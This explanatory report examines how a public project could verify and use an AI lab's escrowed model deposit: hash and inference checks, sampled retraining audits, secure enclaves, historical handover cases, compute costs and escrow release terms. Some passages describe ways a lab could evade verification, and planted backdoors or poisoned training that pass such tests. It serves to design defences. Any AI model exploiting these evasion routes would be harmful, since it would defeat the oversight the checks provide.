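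Huawei's engineers fixed some causes of the differences between builds in the code. They dealt with many more by intercepting the build's requests for values such as the time and returning the same value on every run. Afterwards, between 99.7% and 100% of the files matched. Seven files across the three systems still differed, and the engineers reached 100% by explaining those differences to the auditors. Some differences have to stay, such as digital signatures, which protect the software against tampering.

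The auditors, from a body called HCSEC, confirmed matching builds for eight products. But Shi and colleagues quote HCSEC's complaint that each match was still "a bespoke project", because Huawei's ordinary build process didn't reliably produce one. A lab that agreed to make its deposit testable would probably face similar work, and starting before training would take less effort than reconstructing the settings afterwards.

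US certification of voting machines uses a procedure called a trusted build to avoid relying on the vendor's copy of the software. An accredited laboratory compiles the vendor's source code in front of witnesses and records hashes of the result, which election officials can then compare with hashes of the software on their machines. A public project could do the same with the serving code by compiling it from the deposit and using only that version. It can't do this with the weights, because rebuilding them would mean repeating the whole training run. A tester has to check the finished weights and then check samples of the process that made them.

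### Testing the weights

The tester can start by hashing the deposited weights. If the project runs the model on its own machines, it can hash those weights too, and matching hashes show that the two copies are identical. If the model runs on the lab's servers, the project has to rely on the lab for the second hash. Labs may also serve a compressed version of a model, with fewer bits per weight, and its hash won't match the original's. In that case, the lab should deposit both versions and the program that compresses the original.

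Next, the tester loads the weights with the deposited serving code and compares the model's answers with those of the deployed model. The lab shouldn't know the prompts in advance, because it could then recognise the test and have the deposited model answer on the live service while ordinary users got a newer one. The safest prompts are probably a random sample of queries the project's users have already sent, because the lab answered them before anyone chose the sample.

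The same prompt can produce different answers, because a language model gives each possible next token a probability and then picks one using random numbers. A tester who knows the seed, the value used to generate those numbers, can repeat the same picks. *DiFR* (2025) presents a method for doing this that allows for small numerical differences between machines. With it, a tester could detect almost perfectly, within 300 tokens of output, whether a provider had compressed a model's weights to 4 bits each. A public project should require the lab to log seeds from the first day of service, since nobody can recover them later.

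Without seeds, the tester can collect many answers from each model and use statistics to judge whether they come from the same source. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reviews several such tests. It also describes methods that compare the numbers a model computes while producing its answer. A lab could pass these checks while serving a better model by running that model's answers through the deposited model afterwards and handing over the resulting numbers.

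A related approach could let a project check the service between deposits. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the client picks random points in the provider's calculation and checks them against a trusted copy of the weights. A government with its own copy could run these checks itself, but under escrow the agent would have to run them.

The tester can also repeat the benchmarks, or standard tests, for which the lab has published results. A large drop in score would indicate a damaged file, the wrong tokenizer or a missing instruction in the serving code. But benchmark scores are unreliable for detecting small, deliberate changes. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) altered the training of an image classifier so that it would give chosen wrong answers to ten particular images. All ten changes worked, and accuracy on the ordinary test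 fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%. In the same experiment on a language model with 4 billion weights, all ten changes worked again and accuracy rose slightly. Comparing the deposited and original models' answers question by question would tell the tester more than comparing their total scores, but it would still miss changes that affect only a few unusual prompts.

### Resuming a training run

A deposit containing only weights and serving code could pass all these tests. To find out whether a successor could continue the training, a tester has to resume it from a full checkpoint, run a few hundred steps with the deposited code and data, and compare the error at each step with the lab's logs. If the optimizer's stored values are missing or the data arrive in the wrong order, the errors should diverge from those in the logs.

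This requires a lot of hardware. The 14-terabyte checkpoint of a trillion-weight model would fill the memory of 175 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, with no room left for the calculations. But the test can be short, and a day on 1,000 GPUs would cost $48,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, the price in the Olmo 3 estimate. The engineers' time might well cost more, especially if they had to convert the checkpoint for a different cluster. Success would show that the team that ran the test can use the material, so the project would learn more if a second team ran it without the lab's help.

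A successful restart provides little evidence about the rest of the run, because it uses only one checkpoint and a small part of the data. To check more of the run, the tester can retrain short segments from different points. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes the basic procedure, which builds on earlier work known as proof of learning. During training, the lab saves checkpoints, the settings and the order of the data. The tester then picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training steps from the earlier one to the later one, and checks whether the result is close enough to the later checkpoint.

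### Why honest reruns differ

The result will rarely be identical, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and does so again after adding the second 4. If it starts with 4 + 4, it adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010. GPUs keep more digits, but the order in which they add values can vary with the chip and the software, and the differences build up from step to step.

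The tester therefore needs a tolerance loose enough to pass honest work but tight enough that a dishonest lab can't hide changes within it. To set theirs, Su and colleagues ran the same training on ten kinds of GPU, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD, and recorded how far the gradients differed. (A gradient lists how raising each weight slightly would change the model's error.) They set the limit from the first 100 steps and tested it on the next 3,000 honest ones, of which it wrongly rejected at most 0.43%.

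With a looser limit, the gradient check caught every case of the four kinds of cheating tested, which included skipping a tenth of each batch of data and secretly using less precise arithmetic. The differences were typically hundreds to millions of times larger than the limit. A simpler check, which measured only the overall distance between two sets of weights, did much worse against an attacker who adjusted each change to stay within the tolerance. When checkpoints were 2,000 steps apart, every such attack on the language model got past the simpler check and none got past the gradient check.

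The choice of method therefore matters most when checkpoints are far apart, as they would be in a deposit that the lab updates monthly. These were fine-tuning experiments, though, and the team trained only about 25 million of the language model's 4 billion weights in the cost and attack tests. A lab training a frontier model on thousands of chips would have to recalibrate the limit.

### How many segments to check

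The number of segments to check depends on how much of the run might be false. If a share *f* of the segments is false and the tester checks *k* at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. If 5% of the segments are false and the tester checks 60, the chance is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. If the run has 10,000 segments of equal length, checking 60 takes 0.6% of the computing power of the original run. For a hypothetical run that cost $500 million, the check would cost about $3 million.

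The cost rises steeply as the false share gets smaller.

| False segments out of 10,000 | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one | Share of the run's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 | 0.3% |
| 500 | 59 | 0.6% |
| 100 | About 300 | 3% |
| 10 | About 2,600 | 26% |
| 1 | 9,500 | 95% |

In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) tested the formula on small models with up to 500,000 weights. They faked a tenth of each run and checked ten segments. By the formula, at most 35% of the runs should have passed, but between 31% and 49% did, depending on the type of model. In the worst group, 22 of 45 fakes passed, 21 of them because the random draw missed every faked segment.

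The remaining one passed because the draw selected a segment in which the first 35 of 50 steps were genuine, and the error fell just within the tolerance. The formula assumes that a false segment always fails when checked. If only half of them fail, 60 checks of a run that is 5% false have a 78% chance of detecting a false segment, instead of 95%.

For a public project, false segments are more likely to come from carelessness than from fraud. If a lab forgot to deposit a dataset, some segments couldn't run at all, and the formula applies to those too. If every batch used the missing dataset, the first check would reveal the problem. But if the lab used it only in a final stage that made up 2% of the run, 60 random checks would miss that stage about 30% of the time. The tester should therefore check at least one segment from every stage and choose the rest at random.

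Storage is a bigger obstacle than computing power. Keeping a 14-terabyte checkpoint at the start and end of each of 10,000 segments would take 140 petabytes, and a lab that makes monthly deposits will have deleted nearly all of them. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the lab publish hashes of its checkpoints as it trains, so that it can't change them later. A random draw would then select the segments to check, and the lab would keep only the checkpoints for those segments.

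The lab must not be able to predict, at any point in the run, which segments the tester will choose. If it knows that the tester will choose exactly 60, then once 60 have been chosen, it knows that the rest of the run won't be checked. The tester could instead give each segment an independent 0.6% chance of selection, which is about as likely to catch a run that is 5% false. The hashes must also show that each segment starts where the previous one ended and that the last one ends at the deposited model. Otherwise, the lab could submit records from one run and weights from another.

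Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, go further and record every training step. Their system computes a small fingerprint of the weights each time they change, adds it to a signed chain of records and replays random steps. They tested it on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. Training the largest took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. With the same slowdown, a $500 million run could cost $95 million more, so a project would need a strong reason to choose this system over sampling. The practical version also assumes that the lab can't tamper with a disguised program running on the lab's own machines.

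Reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on its own scored answers, is harder to check in any of these ways because the run itself produces much of the data. Shavit notes that a lab therefore can't commit to that data in advance. It could still save each answer and its score during the run, and a tester could replay the updates from those records. A separate test would have to show that the deposited reward models and training environments reproduce the saved scores.

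### Testing without exposing secrets

A tester who resumes a training run handles almost everything the lab wants to protect. Shavit proposes doing this on a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The lab first hands over only hashes of its records. It later loads the real files onto the cluster, where the tester's program confirms that they match the hashes, reruns the chosen segments and reports whether they passed. Under escrow, the agent or a specialist firm could run the cluster. A government with its own copy could use its own machines, though it might still have promised to keep the training code from most of its staff.

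The project also has to keep its hidden prompts secret from the lab, because it can't safely reuse any the lab has seen, and some may concern subjects such as biological weapons. In a trial, the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute), Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined tried to protect both sides' secrets with a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer that runs only approved code. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes how it worked.

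Anthropic supplied the model, and the institute supplied biology questions and the code to test the model on them. Anthropic could read the code but not the questions, and the institute couldn't see the weights. Both had to approve the code before it ran, and the enclave produced certificates showing that nothing else had run. After setup, the evaluation took less than two hours.

Neither side risked real secrets, because the model was GPT-2, which OpenAI released publicly in 2019, and the questions came from a public dataset. The trial showed that two organisations could agree on what to run and enforce the agreement. It involved no training, and Beers and Toner expect the method to need significant engineering work before it can handle the largest models.

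Security may be the harder problem. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough to protect such tests against a well-resourced state. A lab might reasonably trust an enclave to stop a curious tester but not foreign spies, and ask for a guarded building as well.

In principle, cryptography could remove the need to trust the facility where the material is checked. A zero-knowledge proof lets a lab show that it ran a calculation correctly without revealing the private data involved. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) produced such proofs for training small image classifiers and recommendation systems. Anyone could check a proof in about 10 milliseconds, but producing one for a single training step on a single image took between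 48 and 328 seconds, depending on the precision, and frontier models train on trillions of tokens. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) still ranks cryptographic proof of training among the least mature of 20 ways to monitor or control AI computing. A project signing a contract now should therefore plan to use a trusted cluster.

### What the tests can't find

A model can pass all these tests and still contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt includes a particular trigger. Matching hashes would show only that the deposited model is identical to the live one, so both would contain the backdoor. Hidden prompts would reveal the backdoor only if one of them included the trigger.

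Retraining segments wouldn't necessarily help either. If someone planted the behaviour by poisoning the training data, an honest rerun on the same data would reproduce it. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs have the same limitation. If someone instead tampered with one of 10,000 segments, a tester who checked 60 would have a 0.6% chance of picking it. A deposit that includes the training data at least lets a successor search for poisoned examples, which it couldn't do with the weights alone.

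The tests also can't detect whether the lab has kept a stronger model, a cleaner dataset or a faster training program for itself, because they only compare the deposited material with the contract's list, the lab's records and the service the project receives. Similarly, Shavit notes that a lab could publish verified records of its training runs and still have trained other models in secret. To address this, Shavit proposes that governments track AI chips and inspect samples of them, which is far more than one customer could demand in a contract.

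A public project could more easily ask the lab's engineers which models and tools they actually use. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective in checking many kinds of claims about AI development. The contract could allow these interviews each year and forbid the lab from punishing anyone for answering truthfully. The answers would help most if the contract already gave the project a right to the models and tools the engineers named.

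## Whether a new contractor could take over from the deposit

A new contractor may still fail to use a deposit that passes all these tests. Its engineers may be as skilled as the lab's, but they have never worked with the lab's code, weren't there when the lab chose the settings, and may have different chips. How much this matters depends on which level of use the project needs.

### What outsiders have done with AI models

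| Level | What has happened in public | Evidence that a successor could do it with a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Companies serve open-weight models that others built | Strong |
| Adapt | Companies fine-tune such models, but few repeat the developer's own post-training | Strong for ordinary fine-tuning, mixed for the lab's own methods |
| Continue | A public team resumed its own training, and outsiders can resume a published research run | Weak |
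| Rebuild | A few developers have published complete recipes for much smaller models | Very weak |

Running someone else's model is routine, and ordinary fine-tuning is nearly as common. A new contractor might take longer to run a private lab's model than a published one, because the lab's serving code may depend on the layout of its own cluster, but the work would be familiar.

Repeating what the original lab did after the main training is harder, as the Open-R1 project found. In January 2025, the Chinese lab DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion weights, and a paper describing how it had trained the model. It did not release the training data or code. Within days, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, started Open-R1 to recreate the missing parts. The team planned to train small models on R1's answers, as DeepSeek had done, then recreate the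 reinforcement learning, and finally repeat the whole sequence from a base model.

By May 2025, the team had finished the first step. It used about 350,000 of R1's worked solutions to train a model with 7 billion weights, about 1% as many as R1 has. The new model roughly matched DeepSeek's model of the same size, but the method works only for someone who already has R1 to produce the solutions. The team had much less than a complete deposit would contain, so its experience mainly shows what a successor would face if the lab handed over weights and a description but no training code or data.

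The Swiss institutions behind Apertus have gone furthest in continuing a model's training. Their two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, had each been trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The 2026 version extended the smaller model's training by roughly 27% and the larger one's by 13%. But the Apertus team was resuming its own work, and SwaFlow, whose training outsiders can resume, is far from a frontier system.

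Rebuilding a model has the least evidence behind it. Many governments could afford to retrain Olmo 3 from its published recipe, but a frontier model could need more than a hundred times as much computing.

These examples probably make a takeover look easier than it would be. The Olmo and Apertus teams wrote their documentation for outsiders, while engineers at a private lab write for colleagues who can ask them questions. No frontier lab is publicly known to have handed a full checkpoint and its training code to a competitor, so the closest evidence on unassisted takeovers comes from weapons programs.

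### Fogbank and unwritten knowledge

In 2000, the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear warheads, began work on extending the life of the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The work required new supplies of Fogbank, a secret material. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) reports that the agency had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s. Almost everyone who understood the process had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant survived.

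The agency knew this was one of the programme's highest risks and sensibly planned to open a new plant two years early so it could relearn the process, to practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and to develop a substitute material. But it opened the new plant about a year late, moved money away from the pilot plant, and put off developing the substitute until 2007 because it was confident it could make Fogbank again.

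In March 2007, the agency found problems with its final batches. The first refurbished warhead was a year late, and the problems cost the agency $69 million. It spent $22 million on fixing production, $23 million on the substitute, and $24 million on keeping the assembly plant and its technicians ready while they waited.

TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* describes a 2009 article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which explained that staff had reconstructed the process from historical records and ended up with a purer material than the original. That purity caused the problem, because the warhead needed one of the impurities. The old process had happened to leave enough of it behind, but the original makers didn't know it mattered, so even a full record of what they knew would not have listed it as a requirement.

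In a reply published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the NNSA said that such difficulties were normal when starting production of a complex material, and that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the old. NukeWatch's *Curating the Stockpile* argues that the agency only had to give the work some priority. Both had positions to defend, since the NNSA was answering criticism and NukeWatch was disputing an argument for building new warheads, but they are right that the loss was temporary. GAO also blamed poor management for much of the delay, so not all of the cost should be attributed to forgotten knowledge.

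A software deposit has an advantage over a chemist's notebook because an exact copy includes details that nobody knew were important. If a successor runs the lab's filters on the lab's raw data, it should get the same training data, including any accidental features that helped. It risks losing such details when it has to replace something.

Suppose an old filter fails to remove some duplicate pages, and the repetition happens to help the model recall facts. The successor has no licence for that filter, so it buys a better one. The new filter removes the duplicates, the resulting model recalls facts less well, and nothing in the deposit explains why. Any missing dataset, cloud service or chip-specific program could lead to the same kind of mistake.

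MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, studied unwritten knowledge more broadly, drawing on the history of nuclear programmes and weapons designers' recollections. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definitions. They define explicit knowledge as information that people can put into words or symbols, and so can store and copy, and tacit knowledge as knowledge that nobody has put into words and perhaps nobody can.

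They concluded that if design work stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, nuclear weapons would in an important but limited sense have been uninvented. Anyone who started again would have to reinvent part of the technology. The two researchers wrote in The Independent that physicists on the Manhattan Project had expected designing the bomb to be easy once they had the plutonium or uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because the work would be too simple. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them to solve engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

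Weapon designers have a motive to believe they are hard to replace, so their recollections may overstate the difficulty. The comparison with AI is also imperfect. Some of a weapon maker's skill lies in handling materials and tools, which is hard to describe, whereas engineers train a model by typing commands that a computer can record. The knowledge that goes unrecorded is mostly judgement, such as how to tell a harmless jump in the model's error from the start of a failure, and memory of which promising ideas the lab tried and abandoned. Engineers could write much of this down if someone asked them the right questions.

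### Building a missile from another company's drawings

Armed forces sometimes pay a second company to make a product that another company designed, which is called second sourcing. In *Technical Data Package*, a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, Hale (1985) examined two cases in which the second company received the first company's drawings and specifications but no direct help. A successor lab with a deposit would be in a similar position.

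The larger case was the AIM-7F Sparrow, an air-to-air missile designed by Raytheon. The Navy wanted another company to compete with Raytheon for the guidance and control section, which made up almost 90% of the missile's cost. The section had about 5,000 electronic parts and 20,000 solder joints, and Raytheon's documentation included more than 1,200 drawings.

The Navy gave five companies a guidance unit and the data to study for over a year. It chose General Dynamics, then paid the company for another year to turn Raytheon's data into its own production plans. Even then, people had to resolve "literally hundreds of details and problems" before General Dynamics could use the data package.

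It took nearly seven years from the search for a second company to the start of real competition. Hale attributes three or four of those years to slow officials, tight budgets, faults in the missile's design and the lack of an adequate data package, which still leaves about three years for a customer that avoids all of them. The Navy spent $69 million up front:

- $52 million for General Dynamics' first units and tooling
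- $11 million for a Navy centre to check the data and control changes to the design
- $6 million for Raytheon to prepare the data package

Studies disagree on whether the Navy recovered its money. One found that it saved about $30 million, or 4% of the programme's cost, while two others found that the second company had raised the cost, by 20.5% and 31.4%. The missile became more reliable, and most people involved credited this mainly to General Dynamics' suggestions. A successor lab might similarly notice weaknesses that the original lab had come to accept.

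Hale's other case was the launch computer for HARM, a missile that attacks radars. Texas Instruments had designed the computer and was its only maker. Before choosing a competitor, the Navy's avionics centre set out to build ten working computers from the company's data. It built nine, as part of a $4.7 million effort to check the data. The work took longer than planned because many of the parts came only from Texas Instruments.

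Of 25 companies that the Navy invited, eight showed interest and one, Lear Siegler, made an offer. Its price was about $51,000 per computer for the first production batch, compared with more than $150,000 from Texas Instruments. But Lear Siegler had failed its first inspection, and it had held the contract for only eight months when Hale finished the thesis, so it was not yet clear whether the company could deliver at that price.

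The engineers who built the nine computers learned several lessons that also apply to a model. Texas Instruments kept the master images for its circuit boards separately from the main data package, where a buyer could easily overlook them. The engineers also wanted packages to avoid references to a company's internal standards and to include a document explaining how the device worked. Their most useful warning was that an auditor can confirm that a finished product matches its drawings without proving that anyone could build it from them. Similarly, even if all of a deposit's hashes match, that doesn't prove anyone could build the model from it.

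### Documents alone or documents with help

The original maker can also help the second company by training it directly, selling it a licence with technical assistance, or forming a team with it from the start. Hale gives no matched comparison of these methods with documents alone. The Navy had used direct training successfully for the guidance system of its submarine-launched missiles, but the Naval Air Systems Command's only attempt on a major aircraft item ended in a lawsuit.

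Cost was a common objection. Staff at the Navy's avionics centre told Hale that original makers charged extraordinary fees for help, to make up for profits they expected to lose. The centre believed it could check the data itself for less.

One of the decision guides that Hale reviewed recommends relying on documents when a design is simple, stable and mature. If the technology is hard to transfer, the guide tells buyers to consider whether they need the developer's know-how and can persuade the developer to provide it at a reasonable price. Frontier training is complex and changes every few months, so this test favours buying help. But a lab that the project has just dismissed is unlikely to offer a good price. The project should agree the price of a fixed amount of help, perhaps 500 engineer-days, when it signs the original contract, and should expect to manage without it if the lab goes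 bankrupt.

A model is easier to take over than a missile in one respect, because a lab can copy software without building a factory, whereas most of the Sparrow money went on first units and tooling. A takeover should therefore take much less than seven years. It would need to, because a successor that took even three years would inherit a model several generations old.

Second sourcing is coming back into favour. Breaking Defense's *Multi-sourcing, MOSA and producibility form next level defense acquisition reform* (2026) describes a Pentagon memo that calls for at least two qualified suppliers for "critical program content". *Back to the Future*, by Letts, McGinn and Beutel, finds that officials tend to look for a second supplier only after something has gone wrong, and that the cost of setting one up and testing it puts them off. Small or uncertain orders make the problem worse. A standby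 lab would likewise need regular paid work on the model, since engineers who only wait for an emergency will forget what they learned or move to another job.

### Computing power

A team that understands every file still needs machines to continue the training. The computing required grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights times the number of tokens. Olmo 3, with 32 billion weights and about 6 trillion tokens, took an estimated 56 days on 1,024 GPUs. By that measure, a model with a trillion weights would need about 5.2 times as much computing as Olmo 3 to train on one trillion more tokens, and about 156 times as much for a full run of 30 trillion.

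| GPUs available | One trillion more tokens | Whole run of 30 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 292 days | 24 years |
| 10,240 | 29 days | 2.4 years |
| 102,400 | 3 days | 3 months |
| Cost at Olmo 3's price per GPU-hour | $14 million | $430 million |

The figures in the table are rough. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, which can reduce the computation needed for training several-fold, while very large clusters lose some time to failures and to moving data between chips. By these estimates, a successor with 1,000 GPUs could fine-tune the model and test the checkpoint, but it would take most of a year to add a modest amount of knowledge.

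Even with enough money, a new contractor may not get computing capacity quickly if suppliers have already sold theirs, and building a new data centre takes time. According to GAO, the delay in opening the Fogbank plant was almost exactly as long as the delay to the warhead.

A successor with different chips would face another kind of delay. It would have to convert the checkpoint, rewrite the chip-specific code, and distinguish conversion errors from the small numerical differences that any change of chip produces. An experienced frontier lab could probably do this, but it would have to take chips away from its own models.

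A public project can avoid much of the problem by leasing the training cluster itself and requiring the lab to work there. If it then dismisses the lab, the successor gets the same machines, in the same arrangement, with the original software installed. The Swiss team had something like this, because the national supercomputing centre was a partner in Apertus. But the project has to pay for the cluster even when it is idle, and may have to turn down a lab whose methods depend on the lab's own chips. A cheaper alternative is to buy the right to reserve a suitable cluster at short notice.

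### AI agents as a substitute for explanations

AI agents may make a takeover easier than experience with missiles suggests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. A new contractor could ask such agents to read a million lines of unfamiliar code, work out which settings belong to which checkpoint and write the missing instructions.

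Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents did well at monitoring training but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model to answer users. Moving a model to different chips involves similar code, so agents might be least helpful to a new contractor on that task, even though the contractor would need the most help with it.

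Suppose a takeover involves 100 tasks that would each take an engineer three hours, or 300 hours in total. If agents complete 46 of them correctly, engineers have 162 hours of work left. They also have to check all 100 results to find the 46 that are right. At half an hour each, the checks add 50 hours, so the agents save 29% of the time instead of 46%. The real saving could be smaller, because OpenAI's agents worked inside the company that wrote the code, on tasks its researchers chose to give them. It could also be larger a year from now if the success rate keeps rising.

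Tasks with a clear right answer suit agents best. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models can now complete some tasks with checkable answers that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Much of a takeover consists of tasks with checkable answers. For example, an agent trying to resume a training run can compare the error at each step with the lab's logs, change something, and try again until the two match.

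An agent may be able to rediscover the reason for a choice by experiment, even if nobody wrote it down. At Olmo 3's cost per unit of computing, training a small model with a billion weights on 20 billion tokens costs about $300. An agent could therefore spend around $12,000 to change 40 settings one at a time and see which ones mattered. The Fogbank team might have found the impurity much sooner if its experiments had been this cheap. However, some problems appear only in large models, where each experiment can cost millions of dollars.

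Agents could also reduce the amount of unwritten knowledge, because an engineer's conversation with an agent can be saved, while an explanation given to a colleague in a corridor is lost. As agents do more of a lab's work, their session records may become the best available account of why the code looks as it does, so a project should ask for those records along with the code.

A successor that relies on agents from the dismissed lab is in a much weaker position. The lab could cut off access during the takeover, and its standard terms may forbid customers from using its service to develop a competing model. It might also be able to see the successor's questions and learn which parts of the deposit were causing trouble. The project should arrange for agents from another company or an open-weight model that it can run itself.

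If the deposited model is good at writing code, the successor may also be able to get it running first and then use it to work on the code used to train it. The model would be somewhat out of date and might be weaker than the best commercial agents, but nobody could withdraw it. The licence on release would have to permit this use.

### A handover rehearsal

The best way to test whether a new contractor could take over is to have an outside team try while the lab is still under contract. The Navy did something similar when its engineers built nine launch computers from a company's data. For a model, the project would give a standby team the latest deposit and a suitable cluster, but no contact with the lab. This goes further than an escrow agent's tests because the team has to develop the model as well as confirm that the files work.

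The standby team could come from the project's own staff, a university or a company that might later bid for the work. Its members should never have worked on the model. The project should choose a deposit that the lab made before it knew the rehearsal date, since otherwise the lab could prepare an unusually good one.

| Stage | What the standby team does | Possible pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Serves the model and compares its answers with the live service | Matching results within 5 working days |
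| Adapt | Fine-tunes the model for a task that the lab has also done | 95% of the lab's improvement within 15 days |
| Continue | Resumes training from a full checkpoint for 10 billion tokens | Errors in line with the lab's logs, and 70% of its training speed, within 30 days |
| Rebuild in miniature | Trains a model with a billion weights from the raw data | Results close to the lab's own small model within 45 days |

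No one has tested these pass marks, and a project should adjust them after the first attempt. The last stage also requires the lab to train a small model with the same recipe, so that the team can compare its own model with the lab's.

The Fogbank case suggests that the team should also replace something on purpose, such as a filter, a dataset or the type of chip, and see whether the small model gets worse. If it does, the team has found a detail that the lab may not have known was important, and can add it to the documentation.

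The most valuable product of the rehearsal would be a log of questions. When the team gets stuck, it records what it tried and keeps trying for up to three days. If it still has no answer, it sends the question to the lab through the project. The lab replies in writing within two working days, and the reply becomes part of the deposit. The three-day rule separates questions that a successor could answer itself, with some effort, from those that only the lab can answer.

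Three measures would be more informative than the total number of questions: the number of working days lost, the number of questions that only the lab could answer, and the highest level of use the team reached before it needed the first such answer. Fifty questions about file names might take the team an afternoon, while one about why training fails after 40,000 steps could end a real takeover. Reaching the third level without asking anything would be strong evidence that the deposit works. If the team couldn't serve the model without help, the project would learn that it was paying to store files it couldn't use.

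The work would cost roughly $3 million, or 0.6% of the cost of a $500 million training run. Fifteen engineers paid $500,000 a year each would cost $1.3 million for the 45 days. If each used $2,400 of AI a day, the median for OpenAI's researchers at list prices, that would add $1.6 million. Resuming the training of a trillion-weight model for 10 billion tokens would take three days on 1,024 GPUs and add about $143,000.

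In the sceptics' example, a successor had a 60% chance of being able to use a complete deposit, and the deposit worked after 22% of release events. If rehearsals raised that 60% to 90%, the deposit would work after 32% of release events. If testing also raised the chance that the deposit was complete to 95%, it would work after 51%. These inputs are still guesses, but after two or three rehearsals a project could replace one of them with its own results.

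The project should repeat the exercise about once a year, and after any major change to the training code. At least half the team should be new each time. If the same people return, they will ask fewer questions because they remember the answers, and the project could mistake their experience for an improvement in the deposit. People who leave the team are still useful, because they know how to work on the model and don't work for the lab.

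## Whether release conditions work in time

Under escrow, even a standby team that has rehearsed a takeover must wait for the deposit until an event named in the contract has occurred and the lab can no longer dispute it. A government that keeps its own sealed copy may have to wait for the same event before it can use the copy. Because AI models become outdated within months, the length of the wait matters almost as much as which events allow release.

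### The usual conditions and how a customer proves them

| Event | Wording in a real agreement | Usual proof |
|---|---|---|
| Insolvency | A bankruptcy petition not "set aside within sixty (60) days" (DoD ESI) | Court records |
| End of business | Publisher has "ceased all business operations in the ordinary course" (DoD ESI) | Closed offices, unanswered notices |
| End of support | A material failure to support the product, not fixed within 10 working days of a complaint (Escrow London) | The complaint and a sworn statement |
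| Uncured breach | Publisher is "in breach of any material term or condition" (DoD ESI) | The contract and evidence of the breach |
| Discontinued product | Supplier stops licensing or maintaining the product, in material breach of the main contract (Escrow London) | The supplier's announcement |
| Change of control | A change of control as the main contract defines it (DoD ESI) | Company filings |

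Insolvency is the easiest release condition to prove because the filing is public, but a contract's wording can still leave gaps. The Pentagon's template refers to "Article 7" of the Bankruptcy Code, presumably meaning Chapter 7, which covers liquidation. It doesn't mention Chapter 11, which companies usually file under when they want to keep operating. A lab that filed under Chapter 11 could therefore argue that no release condition had been met, at least until it broke the contract in some other way.

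Breach is harder to prove because the two sides can disagree about whether it is material. The Louisiana agreement, an Iron Mountain form in the Joint Legislative Committee on the Budget's *Agenda* (2018), narrows the condition further by requiring that the breach force the customer to take over the supplier's work "in order to maintain the current operations". A lab that kept an old model running but stopped improving it might never trigger release under this condition, even if the project had paid for the improvements.

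Labs also retire models lawfully. If the contract lets the lab withdraw a model with six months' notice, doing so isn't a breach, and Escrow London's condition wouldn't apply. A public project should make retirement a separate release condition.

Change-of-control clauses can miss the way AI companies change hands. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, including two of its founders, and licensed its models without buying the company. That deal would not have triggered a clause based only on share ownership. Escode's *IDG research*, an interview with two Iron Mountain specialists, mentions agreements that release the code if a founder or lead technologist dies or leaves, which come closer to covering such a deal. A project could instead set a threshold, such as the loss within six months of a third of the engineers who worked on its model.

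In the Association of Corporate Counsel's webcast *Implementing a Best Practice Technology Escrow Program for Your Organization's IP* (2006), sponsored by Iron Mountain, a lawyer for JPMorgan Chase listed the release conditions and the procedure for disputing them among the points that customers and suppliers negotiate most heavily. The lawyer considered failure to support the software one of the most important conditions. A supplier can easily contest that condition.

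### A contested release, day by day

Suppose a project asks for its deposit under the Louisiana agreement. The days below are working days.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The project sends Iron Mountain a request that names the release condition |
| By 5 | Iron Mountain sends the lab written notice |
| By 25 | The lab can reply with "contrary instructions", a signed letter denying that the condition occurred or saying that the lab has cured it |
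| 25 | If the lab hasn't replied, Iron Mountain may release the deposit |
| After 25 | If the lab has replied, the dispute goes to arbitration |

An uncontested release therefore takes about five weeks, though small errors can lengthen it. According to Escode's interview, a release stalls if the customer's designated contact has left and nobody has updated the record. The agent can also require payment of any overdue fees first. If US export controls cover the deposit, the customer must certify that the release complies with them, which could be awkward for a project with several member governments.

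In arbitration, each side appoints an arbitrator, and those two choose a third, who decides alone. The agreement limits the written arguments to 10 pages and the hearing to two days in Boston, but it sets no deadline for choosing the arbitrator, holding the hearing or issuing the decision. If choosing the arbitrator took 20 business days, preparing for the hearing 30, the hearing 2 and the decision 21, the project would receive the deposit on business day 98, about four and a half months after asking for it. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the newest models' time horizon would have grown 2.4-fold by then.

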